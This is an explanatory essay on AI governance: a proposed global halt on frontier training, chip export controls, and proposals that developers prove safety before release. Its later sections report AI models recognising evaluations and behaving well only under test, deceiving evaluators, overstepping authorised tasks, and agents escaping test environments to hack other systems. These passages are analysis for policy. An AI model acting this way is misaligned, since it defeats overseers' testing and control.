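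Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares published their own draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They advise against smaller first steps because they think the situation is already out of hand. Scher and colleagues allow for stages, since countries have usually built up arms control that way. Their approach is more realistic, but it takes time, which they also think is short.

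### Could a halt hold?

Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection that nobody has permanently given up a general-purpose technology still stands. The writer Bill McKibben had cited precedents such as China giving up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. McKibben also cited the pesticide DDT and the ozone-destroying gases CFCs, but both had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably has none. MIRI's own examples are the Biological Weapons Convention, which Joy also used, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Its researchers concede that these are imperfect because AI will be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before the point at which its development must stop.

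The best reply is that a halt need not be permanent. If Japan kept firearms out of use for even a century, that was longer than Yudkowsky thought safety research might need. MIRI would also let countries keep using existing AI, so they would give up only the next generation of models.

Countries also have strong incentives to cheat. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt with China would gain perhaps two years before someone else did. If Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence would kill its makers too, nobody gains by building it first, unlike in an ordinary arms race, and each country mainly needs assurance that the others have stopped. This reasoning works only for governments that accept his premise. A government that put the risk at 10% might take the gamble,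 especially if it suspected its rival of cheating. Inspections could reduce that suspicion, but the Executive Council acts by unanimous consent, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Either could also leave with a year's notice.

Diplomacy has not come close to an enforced global halt. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework could exist without stopping any training runs. The agreement between Trump and Xi to share information on AI dangers resembles the first stage of the path MIRI describes, but the later stages require both countries to limit training, and Trump has refused to slow down.

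Governments have gone further in controlling chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to evade existing restrictions.

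The rule is good evidence that a government can try to regulate who uses a chip as well as who owns it, which any halt would require. It also exposes a loophole in the earlier controls, which let Chinese laboratories use chips abroad that they could not import. Closing the loophole completely might only slow them down. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) said the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all such access. The rule is also the reverse of what Yudkowsky asked for, since it holds back a rival while American laboratories carry on. It gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the bottleneck a halt relies on.

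Even perfect control of chips would eventually fail if training kept needing fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 12 in four years, fewer than the draft treaty would monitor. By the same estimate, a single breakthrough, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought that a superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, and that nobody could realistically enforce a limit that low.

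MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. This is the least convincing part of the programme. It revives Joy's idea of limiting the pursuit of knowledge, and it faces the problem he saw of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Restricting research would be harder still once AI systems could do it themselves, and they already do a growing share of it at the leading laboratories. A halt that began soon could plausibly last several years, but seems much less likely to last decades.

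A halt would also concentrate power, since two governments would control the rules for everyone else's large-scale computing. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but they reply that the present course carries "far greater" authoritarian risk, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks people could control it. Yet six months earlier, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two of the same researchers rated the risk of a bad lock-in as medium under both a halt and continued light regulation.

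Finally, a halt would forgo the benefits that better models might have brought. The draft treaty preserves some of these by permitting narrow systems for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and self-driving cars, but it rules out more capable general models that could help in all three areas. Scher and colleagues also expect costs to industry and financial markets, which they accept because they think racing towards superintelligence is riskier. Their argument is persuasive if the risk of extinction is 10%, but a one-in-a-million risk would not justify decades of lost progress. Nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to settle the matter, so the decision depends heavily on which side has to produce the evidence.

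## Requiring developers to prove safety before deployment

The burden of proof can decide whether a model goes on sale. Suppose a regulator tolerates one serious failure in 10,000 uses, and a developer runs 3,000 independent tests without seeing any. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about ten times what the regulator tolerates. The model may well be safe enough, but a model that failed at five times the tolerated rate would still have a 22% chance of passing every test.

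Neither side can prove its case with this evidence, so the model stays off the market if the developer has to show that it is safe and goes on sale if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous. The developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, and a single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 47,000.

Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have argued that developers should have to prove their systems are safe before deploying them. Many of them want licensing, and several use the term "affirmative safety" to mean that developers would have to give the licensing authority positive evidence that the risks are acceptable, rather than only a lack of evidence of danger.

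### What developers would have to show

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, suggested that a developer should need a government licence to release a frontier model widely. To get the licence, the developer would have to show that it had met safety standards, including testing the model for dangerous abilities and letting outside experts examine it. They also considered requiring a licence for development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally. They advised that if a developer could not confidently reduce a model's severe risks, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

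Their sample rules are more lenient when the evidence is unclear. If an assessment found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty, the developer could release the model under close monitoring, with limits on who could obtain a copy. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, those restrictions could be lifted. The developer with 3,000 clean tests would probably get its licence. Under Wilson's duty to rebut, an ambiguous result would leave the restriction in place.

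*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, proposed a much stricter rule. Above a certain amount of compute, a company could not start training a model until it had convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low, and government inspectors would check its evidence. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, no evidence would be enough, and only an international consortium could train models. Miotti's examples of useful evidence include proof that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative and that jailbreaking it (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) would cost more than $100,000.

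Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter to members of Congress, has the longest list of things developers would have to prove. The two groups wanted a federal body to refuse deployment unless the developer could show that an advanced system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its potential benefits outweighed its risks. They compared this body to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is an odd model because American carmakers certify their own cars and the agency does not approve them before sale.

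*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of harm, and that developers show they are below it before developing or deploying a high-risk model. Its examples are 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock and 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI. It does not specify whether these figures apply to a year, a model or a company. If developers could measure loss of control in independent tests, showing that the risk was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

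A developer could present such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. The developer chooses the argument, which might be that the model is too weak to do serious harm, that safeguards would contain it, or that it would reliably not use its dangerous abilities. The reviewer could be a separate team in the company, an outside auditor or a regulator. A regulator might refuse a licence because of a weak case, but if the law required developers only to share their safety cases, a weak one might have no consequence.

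The most detailed procedure is in *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Before training, the developer would describe its safety and security measures to a new federal agency and predict how capable the model would be at several points during training. If the model was far more capable than predicted, the agency could pause the training. Meanwhile, the developer and the agency would agree on a list of safety requirements and on experiments to test each one. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the experiments, since a developer might report false results. A developer that failed a requirement could run more experiments, change the model or accept a narrower release. The agency could later fine the developer or revoke the certificate.

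Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, focused on who should set the limits. They did not trust companies to do it alone, and cited a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts wanted third parties to set them. Developers would then have to show that their models stayed within the limits. Crossing some limits would stop development or deployment, while crossing others would only require stronger safeguards. If the evidence is inconclusive because the plausible range for a model's effect includes the limit, Raman and colleagues want evaluators to collect a larger sample. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide whether the model can be sold in the meantime.

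Little evidence suggests that these proposals descend from Wilson's. Neither *Affirmative safety* nor the licensing letter cites Wilson or any work on the precautionary principle. Miotti defends placing the burden of proof on developers as standard practice in risk management. The usual precedents are nuclear power, aviation and medicine, where regulators have long asked for evidence before granting approval. These precedents make the case easier to defend than a general appeal to precaution, but reactors and aircraft have a much narrower range of uses than frontier models. The closest thing to a common source is the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose forecasts about thinking machines both Joy and Miotti cited.

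### What tests can prove

The calculation about 3,000 tests assumed that the tests were independent and representative of real use, but tests of AI models often are neither. Three thousand versions of the same question may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so they might provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent tests. Some users also search hard for the one request that gets past the safeguards, and a regulator would learn little about these attempts from a random sample of ordinary requests. Raman and colleagues considered the safeguards of early 2025 so easy to get around that they wanted regulators to set some limits as if the safeguards did not exist.

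An even harder problem is that a model may recognise a test. Wasil and colleagues pointed to early evidence of this in 2024, and Buhl and colleagues warned that a model might deliberately change its behaviour to pass. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, another 30,000 clean results would add almost no evidence that it is safe. Raman and colleagues therefore counted the ability to persistently deceive evaluators as an intolerable risk in itself, though evaluators would still have to detect the deception.

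Some harms are also too rare to test for. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1 in 10 million per year on the chance that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Confirming this by observation alone would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. A developer would instead need to explain why the system could not or would not cause the harm, which requires some understanding of how it works.

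Wasil and colleagues proposed a way to test that understanding. The developer would receive perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them trained to disobey when they infer that nobody is paying attention. The developer would have to pick these out using only cases in which all the models gave identical answers. This is a good test because a developer could not pass it by looking at behaviour. But in 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' inner workings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

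### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the proposals demand proof of safety that nobody knows how to provide. Miotti conceded this, writing that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Buhl and colleagues replied that a regulator need not wait for this problem to be solved, because a company that cannot show that a sufficiently dangerous system is safe should not deploy it.

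The reply is consistent, but it turns the approval requirement into a moratorium of unknown length for the most capable models, and supporters should defend it as one. The rule is much milder for weaker models, because a developer can argue that they are not capable of great harm. Buhl and colleagues thought this argument plausible for 2024 systems but expected it to stop working as models improved.

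Even a well-written safety case may make a system seem safer than it is. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics in other industries have made this complaint, and that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

Another worry is that requiring approval would favour large companies. *Certified Safe* concedes that the process might be prohibitively expensive for small firms and new entrants, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents. OpenAI's Sam Altman had added to this worry by endorsing licensing before the US Senate. Both proposals suggest subsidies for smaller companies, and a high compute threshold would exempt most of them. The exemption would protect a start-up that builds on existing models, but it would do much less for a company trying to overtake OpenAI, because that company would have to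 cross the threshold.

Approval might also be too easy on large companies. The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who expected a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which licensed companies faced no real liability for harm. She objects to licensing that replaces liability, but a legislature could impose both. Buhl and colleagues suggest that courts or regulators could later use a company's safety case to judge whether it had been negligent.

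The broadest objection is that precaution ignores the risks of delay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because strict regulation creates dangers too. Slow approval of medicines, for example, protects patients from bad drugs but harms those whom a good drug would have helped. Thierer applied the same reasoning to AI when he objected to the loss of trial and error. Anderljung and colleagues shared some of this concern, fearing that badly designed rules would hold back AI safety research.

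Sunstein's objection is persuasive against a rule based only on the dangers of release. Raman and colleagues come close to such a rule when they call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify them. Under the licensing letter's proposal, benefits count too, but the developer has to prove them as well. The objection is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes. Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, provided regulators consider the costs.

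Waiting for evidence of danger can also do great harm. *Certified Safe* describes how an American company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs.

Miotti similarly objected that the safety policies AI companies write for themselves presume a model to be safe "until proven otherwise". A company tests for dangerous abilities and carries on if it finds none, so the public bears the risk of whatever the tests missed. This fairly describes the first stage of most such policies, although their promise to halt when safeguards are not ready puts some of the burden back on the developer.

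### Who had to prove what in 2026

OpenAI has voluntarily adopted part of the proposals by requiring its researchers to make a case for safety, though they make it to their own employer. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

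The process has stopped at least one product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September after planning to release it in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a valuable release on safety grounds. But the tests had found faults, so OpenAI could have made the same decision under a rule that presumed models safe. A model that showed no faults in inconclusive tests would be a tougher test of the company's safety cases.

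OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), recorded more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated, which makes clean results weaker evidence of safety.

The United States moved towards licensing while denying doing so. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for the earlier draft after calls from technology leaders, and one concern was that voluntary review might become licensing. The law journal Just Security noted that the order created no mandatory licence, and argued that the administration could not lawfully create one without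 authority from Congress.

The government soon found another way to control releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the more restricted Mythos 5. Later in June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treated the resulting system as licensing in practice.

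Who must prove what under this system is hard to tell. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers bear the practical burden because they lose sales while they wait, but they have no public standard to meet. The government, in turn, does not have to show publicly that a model is dangerous. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. The James Madison Institute warned that an administration with this power could demand political concessions from AI companies in return for approval. Published requirements like those in *Certified Safe* would reduce that danger because a company could show which requirement it had met.

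The European Union has clearer rules but no general licence. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer may try to rebut the presumption. This is the closest current AI law comes to Wilson's duty to rebut, but the consequences of failing to rebut are much milder. The developer may still release the model but must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

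After release, the European Commission has to find a problem before it can act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Developers therefore have to show that they have managed the risks, but they do not have to convince the Commission before release.

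The first test of these powers may concern events before any release. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, developers don't have to prove anything to the Commission during testing, when these agents escaped. The 2023 licensing letter has the same gap, because it would require proof only before deployment. Miotti and *Certified Safe* would both require evidence before training began.
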